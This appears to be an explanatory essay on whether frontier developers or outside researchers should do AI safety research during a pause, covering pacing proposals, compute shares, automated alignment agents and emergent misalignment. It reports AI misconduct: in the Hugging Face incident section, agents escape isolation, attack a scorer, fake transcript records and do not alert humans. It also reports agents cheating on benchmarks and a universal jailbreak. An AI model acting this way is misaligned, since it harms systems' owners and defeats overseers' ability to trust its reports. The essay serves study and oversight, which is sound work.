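# Who should carry out AI safety research during a pause: the developers themselves or outside researchers

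## What a pause is and what counts as safety research

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the ways an AI system could cause serious harm. Most people who want AI development to pause or slow down want time for this research, which they think has fallen behind the systems. The research needs models to study, and a handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, control the computers that run the most capable ones. These frontier developers largely decide who may examine a model and how closely. When one of them pauses or slows down, it can have its own staff use the time for safety research, or it can give outside researchers access to its models. Outside researchers are people the developer does not employ, who may work at nonprofits, universities, other companies or government bodies. A government could also decide for the developer who does the research.

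A model of this kind is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer feeds it text and other data on thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights to improve its output. The longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Later stages shape how it behaves as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and a researcher who can compare them can see roughly when a behaviour first appeared. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it or look at its internal activity. Customers normally send requests over the internet and get answers back, without access to the weights.

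Before releasing a model to customers, a company often deploys it internally, for its own staff only. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a capability index charted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to calculate that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. An outsider who had only the public product was, on average, studying a weaker system than Anthropic's staff were using.

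### Four kinds of safety research

Some safety researchers invent methods, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Much of this work is called alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Other researchers test models. Dawn Song, a computer scientist and a vice president at Meta, cites CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. She reports that frontier agents can now do so.

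Checking a developer's claims is a separate job, because a company can publish a great deal and still leave out what matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that although his company's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An outside evaluator could, for example, work inside the company and check whether staff follow its announced safety rules.

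Finally, researchers investigate incidents. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. METR published an investigation in August. Work like this depends on records of what the agents did, and the companies involved hold those records.

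Independence matters more for some of the four kinds of work than for others. If a company's staff invent a better training method and publish it, others can try it, so it makes little difference who paid for the work. The public gains much less when a company certifies its own honesty. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a related distinction in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He separates safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). Inventing methods falls under safety progress, while testing, checking and investigating mostly serve risk evaluation. A pause is a form of capability restraint and does not by itself provide the other two.

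### What a pause halts

People use the word "pause" for at least four different things, and much of the disagreement about pauses comes from this.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes two versions of a pause by a single company. In the first, the company stops all its frontier training runs. In the second, it also stops the small experiments meant to improve capabilities. In either version, the company defines the pause around its own teams, moves staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow.

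A developer can instead halt release, withholding a model from customers while its staff may keep using it and training the next one. OpenAI paused in this way in September 2026, when it delayed its Astra model and used the time to strengthen safeguards.

Other proposals would limit the use of AI in AI research. They respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. One option is a waiting period, a fixed period when a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Brinton would go further and let companies use only publicly released models in their own research and development. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who introduced a series on the subject by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls this kind of limit the biggest question in the current debate.

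The most sweeping version of a pause is a general halt that binds every developer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, participants in a 2023 debate broadly agreed that under such a halt, governments would ban models above some level of training compute (the computation used to train them), monitor the supply of high-performance chips to enforce the ban at home, and refuse to export such chips to countries that did not join.

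Pacing is slower growth without a halt. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares it to flattening a curve, in which society goes faster when it is comfortable with its defences and slower when it is not. He distinguishes input limits, which cut the resources going into AI development; safety gates, which a developer must clear before going on; and speed limits, which cap how much progress may happen at a time. He also warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation, since a government could slow frontier development without imposing substantive safety requirements, and then nobody would have to use the time for safety research.

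### From the 2023 letter to autumn 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed the letter, but no frontier developer halted training.

When the Centre for Effective Altruism held its debate on pausing later that year, the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month version. Astral Codex Ten reports the usual objections. Companies probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so progress might come in one jump when the pause ended. The companies most concerned about safety would also be the most likely to comply, and would fall behind the rest. A pause would allow time for alignment research,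 but that research goes better with advanced models to experiment on. Some participants therefore preferred a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous. Others wanted a "regulatory" pause, lasting until a government agency was ready to monitor new models. Nora Belrose, who opposed pausing, argued that safety researchers might need government approval during a pause, in case their work also advanced capabilities, and that this would slow them down.

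People inside the industry revived the idea in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, says the month's public argument began with his posts. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared on September 12. Within two days, Elon Musk had written that "Dario is right" and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told his staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026) in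 *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The other reason was the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage, but he worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

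His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Last, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He says that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, and that none of them means halting training.

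Amodei also explains that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment risks to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

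Amodei's argument is strongest for inventing and testing methods, which need a model able to misbehave in the relevant way. Belrose made a similar case in 2023, saying that theory developed before there were interesting systems to study had led the field astray. Daniel Filan, another participant, answered that some of that theory had pointed in the direction alignment research later took. Amodei's argument is weaker for the rest of safety research. Governments and nonprofits could have used 2023 to train evaluators and set up a monitoring agency, which is roughly what supporters of a regulatory pause wanted. And if, as he argues, a slowdown is worth having because today's models are so instructive, outside researchers who cannot access those models gain little from it.

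The second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on November 30. By then evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and a White House accord had endorsed similar steps for the industry. Amodei now outlined federal legislation on five principles:

- Risk assessment: companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
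- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives such evaluators roughly employee-like access.
- A speed limit: a waiting period, among other possible rules, keeps AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding.
- Pacing the frontier: the pace of AI development itself becomes a matter for legislation.

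To pace development, Amodei leans towards blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. He wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also announced voluntary measures, including a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. In the five principles, outsiders are mainly testers and checkers.

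Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the point about small risks more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei about the pause itself in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international deal.

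### Inside, outside and in between

At one extreme, the developers do the research themselves. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a plan in case the world fails to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts, which might be two months or six. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research with AI systems close to superintelligence. The plan depends on those companies already having good alignment teams, since a few months would leave hardly any time to bring in outside researchers. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and would prefer a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. Over that time, the companies' current researchers would presumably lose much of their advantage over outsiders.

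Other writers do not think the industry should supervise itself at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere but points out that his company is winning the race he wants to slow, and that his proposals all benefit it. Karpf thinks outside monitors achieve little without the force of government behind them. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, trusts governments no more than companies to set the pace, and would give that decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks her colleagues overrate the danger of involving the public. These arguments are mostly about who sets the pace and who holds the companies to it. One could accept all of them and still leave the laboratory work to company staff, because the companies have the models and the expertise.

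Most of the concrete proposals fall between leaving safety research entirely to developers and giving it entirely to outsiders. Amodei keeps the research in the company and brings evaluators in to check it. Irving's one-company pause also relies on the developer's own staff. Lifland, despite his objections, supports mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the AI Futures Project has also proposed reserving a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research. Gan, an economist, asks whether that computing power should come from customers or from capability research. In his baseline model, diverting it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the risk from full-speed development is assumed to be lower. The model has a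 single AI lab dividing its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, so it doesn't address whether the lab's own staff or outsiders should get the safety share.

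## Why much safety research is done inside the developers

Safety research has six main inputs. Researchers need current models to study, and for some questions they also need checkpoints and training data. They need computing power for their experiments. They increasingly use AI agents to read papers, write code and run experiments. They need to talk to staff who know how a model was made. Finally, someone must be able to change the next training run so that good methods reach the models people use. A frontier developer has all six. Outside researchers can buy some of them and must ask a developer for the rest.

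How much each input matters depends on the kind of research:

| Input | Inventing methods | Testing models | Checking a developer's claims | Investigating incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current models | Weaker models do for a start; the final trial needs a frontier model | Essential | Essential, in the exact version released | Essential, in the version involved |
| Checkpoints and training data | Helpful | Helpful for tracing when a behaviour appeared | Essential if the claim concerns training | Helpful for finding the cause |
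| Computing power | From one chip to thousands | Moderate | Little | Little |
| AI labour | Very helpful where progress has a score | Very helpful | Helpful for reading records | Very helpful for reading logs |
| Staff who know how the model was made | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Essential |
| Power to change the next training run | Essential for putting a method to use | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Essential for preventing a repeat |
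| **Possible outside?** | Yes on open models; no on a frontier model in training | Yes, once the developer gives access | Only with the developer's records and staff | Only with records from the companies involved |

Outsiders can do early work on new methods without anyone's permission. They can download open models, whose weights the developer has published, and retrain them on a rented chip. Many tests require only sending requests to a model, though closer access can reveal more.

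Checking claims is harder, even for a government. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work it found a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute did not have the right version of the product, so it could not properly test whether the problem was fixed in the final version.

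### People, money and computing power

Good counts of safety staff are scarce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gave a rough worldwide estimate of 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The field has probably grown since that estimate. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) guessed in March that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If she is roughly right about the companies, a good part of the field works outside them. But the developers' own teams are specialised. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists groups at Google DeepMind for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), for using AI systems to help oversee other AI systems, and for automating alignment research.

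The gap in computing power is much wider. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it divides its computing power. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If a third of that went to research and development, 6 percent of that third would be about $200 million in three months.

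Some safety work uses computing power without producing research. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and said that new safety monitoring increased the computing power it used by about 20 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Such monitoring has to run wherever the company's models run, so outsiders could not take it over, though they could check how well it works.

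Outside researchers rely mostly on grants. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, invited anyone to apply for grants to improve AI capability testing, and expected to award between $200,000 and $5 million per project over six months to two years. Other grants are much smaller. Landes (2026) reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, had made 77 quick grants totalling a little over $50,000, about $650 each. Governments also fund some work. UK AISI, a British government institute, runs the Alignment Project, which includes work on how to check AI output when people lack the time or expertise to judge it. Anthropic's fellowship programme brings in outside researchers to work with its staff, which gives them resources that a grant could not buy.

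More funding could close part of this gap. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A government or a rich foundation could rent some of the rest, although Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow. But however much funding outside researchers had, they could not get a frontier model's weights or checkpoints unless the developer agreed to share them.

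A slowdown could also free computing power inside the companies. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit how much of it companies use to improve capabilities and let them use the rest for safety research and for serving outside users. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would make each company log what its chips are doing, as a basis for publishing how it divides its computing power. Companies could also free computing power by serving customers less. In Gan's model, doing this early reduces the risk almost as much as the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research, with the two within one percentage point of each other.

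### Older models may mislead

Developers' staff can work on the newest models, and outsiders often cannot. This matters if results from weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones. Nora Belrose's 2023 case against pausing rested partly on this concern. In her view, alignment depends on researchers seeing a model misbehave, choosing a correction and checking whether it worked. She argued that a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well, so they would be refining solutions to old problems. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) made a similar case for working at the frontier.

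Suppose a technique has a one-in-four chance of failing on each new generation of models. The chance that it still works after three generations is about 42 percent, and a researcher whose models are three generations behind cannot find out whether it does.

Belrose's argument is more about which models researchers use than about who employs them. If a developer gives an outsider access to its newest model, both are equally well placed to see what goes wrong. Anthropic has begun to do something like this for its embedded evaluators. If a method needs retesting on every new model, even insiders testing it on today's frontier models can't know whether it will work on a much stronger one. People who want a pause in order to find methods that will work for any future system have less reason to care about having the latest model.

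### From a finding to the next training run

An insider who finds a better way to train a model can ask a colleague to use it next month, while an outsider has to publish it and hope a developer adopts it. During a short pause, this difference might determine whether a finding has any effect before training resumes.

Amodei also argues that a developer can influence its competitors, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". In his second essay on pacing, he explains how it is supposed to work. A company develops safety methods and publishes them for others to adopt. Its good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match those practices. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says that when a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations,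 he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

An outside nonprofit cannot put this kind of pressure on OpenAI or Google, since it does not compete with them for customers and hires few of the same engineers. But Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His evidence that it works is mostly his own experience of recruiting. His account also relies heavily on publication, and other companies can adopt a published method whether it came from Anthropic or from a university.

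The main objection is that developers have a financial interest in what the research finds. A finding that a model is safe lets the company sell it, while a finding that it is dangerous can cost months of revenue. Mills reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that industry insiders doubt whether the race for AI supremacy, with some $7 trillion at stake, can be reconciled with safety. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission. That may well be true, but job candidates and customers can only reward what they can see, so competition gives a company little reason to publish an unwelcome result that nobody outside knows about. In 2023 Anthropic conceded of its forecast of rapid AI progress that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

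### Secrets

Giving outside researchers access to a model's weights or training methods increases the number of people who might leak or lose them. A leak during a pause would be especially damaging, because a rival that had not paused could use it to catch up, and the pause might then collapse. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping the research inside the developer avoids this added risk, though employees can also leak.

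Developers can sometimes let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an outside group, wanted to test the model on questions Google had not seen, and Google did not want to give away the weights. They used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can prove which program is running. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted questions and weights went into the enclave, where the model produced answers that only the institute could decrypt and grade. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

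The trial addresses the security objection for testing by question and answer. Research that retrains a model or examines its internal activity would need a more elaborate arrangement. An enclave also doesn't prevent staff from revealing a developer's secrets in conversation, which is often how outsiders learn them.

### One team in charge

A single organisation can choose the most important problems, give them its best people and stop projects that are failing. This is difficult for a scattered field of grant-funded groups. Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher, thinks management matters more than how long a pause lasts. If governments imposed a pause late in AI development, he would rather have one year under Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research than three years under the average AI company leader.

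His reason is that AI systems would do most of the safety research in such a pause. The speed of that research would then depend on how capable a system the managers trusted and how well people understood the results. In Kwa's made-up example, one model speeds up research tenfold and carries a 0.2 percent yearly risk of existential catastrophe, while a stronger one speeds it up fortyfold at a yearly risk of 5 percent. Managers could get the equivalent of ten years of ordinary research by running the weaker model for a year, at a total risk of 0.2 percent, or the stronger one for three months, at about 1.25 percent, which is roughly six times the risk. Kwa expects that safety research could progress more than ten times as fast under good management as under bad management.

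This supports putting one capable team in charge, but hardly supports leaving the developers in charge by default, since the person Kwa would choose works outside them. Kwa allows that company chiefs might manage safety research well because of their experience with capability research. In that case he would still prefer Shlegeris or Sam Altman to the American or Chinese government. A critic replied that if alignment is so hard that humanity dies soon after any fixed pause ends, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause, whoever is in charge.

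A company's managers also decide whether its best engineers work on alignment or on next quarter's product, and they would still be tempted to favor the product during a pause that let product work continue. A public body with the same models and budget could set priorities too, if it could hire people good enough to do so.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Kwa's argument assumes that AI can do much of the research, and a study from August 2026 offers some support for this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Chen was a fellow at Anthropic, Kirchner works there and Wen is at Berkeley.

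For each failure, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write it up as a short paper. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model, with two to seven billion weights, for about half an hour on one chip. All five could read each other's results before trying again. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

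closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

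The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, though these were still far smaller than frontier models.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents working for two full days cost about $960, excluding the chips used for training, which is less than one researcher's eight-hour day.

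The comparison favors the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and revise it, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct and that researchers at frontier companies might have had stronger ideas. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. The agents also tended to propose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers.

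In another experiment, the researchers used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Outsiders could not have downloaded this checkpoint. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, create training data for it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training.

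In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat human researchers at getting a weak model to teach a stronger one, according to TokenFeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world*. The work took five days and cost $18,000. But the winning method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Outsiders would not have learned this without a developer's help.

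### What the agents do badly

All ten of these failures already had benchmarks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls such problems "number-go-up tasks", because anyone can see whether the number went up. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and some questions are hard to turn into such tasks, such as whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

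*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Agreement was 53 percent before the discussions and 68 percent when the team counted only scores given after discussion and with strong confidence. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, on which the estimated agreement among researchers was 77 percent. AI models then picked the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

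With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs that addressed different research questions. The human judgments are also a weak standard. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models had done little thinking and no web searches. The test may therefore understate how well both researchers and models can judge proposals, but it gives no reason to let AI choose research projects.

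*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar conclusion. It had six language models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research in four fields, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what those fields published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but were far behind on concrete approaches.

Poor judgement by AI agents would matter less if people could reliably catch the resulting mistakes, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that they often could not. Alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.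 The danger seems greatest when one company runs the agents, reviews their work and wants to resume training. Outside reviewers with different methods would at least have a chance of noticing the errors.

### Whether AI labour favours the insiders

Developers already use a great deal of AI labour. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Agents that run inside the company can use its code, checkpoints and newest models.

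Outside researchers can use AI agents too, as long as developers sell access to them. Opus 4.8 cost Chen's team, which has published its code, a few dollars an hour. A small nonprofit could now run experiments that would have needed a department a few years ago, which reduces the advantage of having many staff.

It also makes computing power more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on labour, human or AI, and on the computing power available for experiments:

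progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

On this formula, ten times as much labour gives about 3.5 times as much progress if the number of chips stays the same, and ten times as much if the chips also increase tenfold. METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the accompanying growth in computing power. The formula describes capability research, and safety research may need fewer chips. Chen's agents needed only half an hour on one chip for each attempt, because they were working on small models and short tasks. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make every experiment longer and more expensive. For that work, an outside group with many agents but few chips would fall further behind the developers unless someone lent it computing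 power along with the models.

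## What outside researchers add

A frontier developer has everything it needs for safety research, but outside researchers can find problems its staff missed, check what the company says about its models, and ask questions the company has no reason to ask. There are good examples of all three from 2025 and 2026, along with cases in which insiders saw the problem first.

### Emergent misalignment

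In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, a team led by the nonprofit Truthful AI, fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. It occurred in about 20 percent of answers from GPT-4o and 50 percent from the later GPT-4.1, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

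The team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither had the effect. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough by themselves. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

The experiment required little access. OpenAI sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers, and the team also found the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder. OpenAI's staff could have run the same experiment, but a company that sells a coding assistant has little reason to train one to write bad code.

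Insiders then took the work further than the discoverers could. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance. They looked for a cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. By comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, they narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that could switch the misbehaviour on or off. The strongest corresponded to a "toxic persona". This analysis required GPT-4o's weights. They also found an apparent cure, since further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

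Harmless fine-tuning may be a weaker fix than it first appeared. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that it can hide the problem from general tests while leaving it in place for requests that resemble the original training examples. A developer that relied on the general tests would have thought its model was fixed.

By 2026 university researchers were also using open models to study the internal causes of misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four of these models at the University of Bonn. Strengthening a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

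Anthropic researchers had meanwhile found that the effect can also arise when a model learns to cheat in the company's real training environments, which outsiders could not use. The UK AI Security Institute followed up on this finding using substitute environments and published its code and checkpoints (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

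### The attack on Hugging Face

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incident, begins in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they could all reach. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. The agents also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who responded to an Artifactory outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the system, which unintentionally erased the agents' notes, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

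By July 8, agents stuck on problems from ExploitGym had set up a new board. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

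Insiders had seen early signs about six weeks before the attack, but the victim was the first to report the break-in. OpenAI then invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents that had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The public had previously heard of only one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

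The outsiders also corrected the common explanation that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's account called looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, although it also covered the agents' attempts to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help the agents.

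In at least 96 transcripts, the investigators found agents faking the record of what they had done. The transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run, or output the agent had changed. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

This work depended on unusual access. OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The investigators spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and analysed the data using about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not run the main model behind the attack, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

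The data the investigators first received was incomplete. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in all. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Wijk and colleagues revised their report substantially after each return visit. An early scan for deception had missed the faked commands, which they found only on the last visit.

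The agreed scope left two important questions to OpenAI: how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the company's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI reported that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model, but outsiders had no way to check this. However, the outsiders did describe, at least in outline, the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, which Forlini noticed were missing from OpenAI's own report. The agents had been told to use only one specified weakness in each target.

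### When insiders see it first

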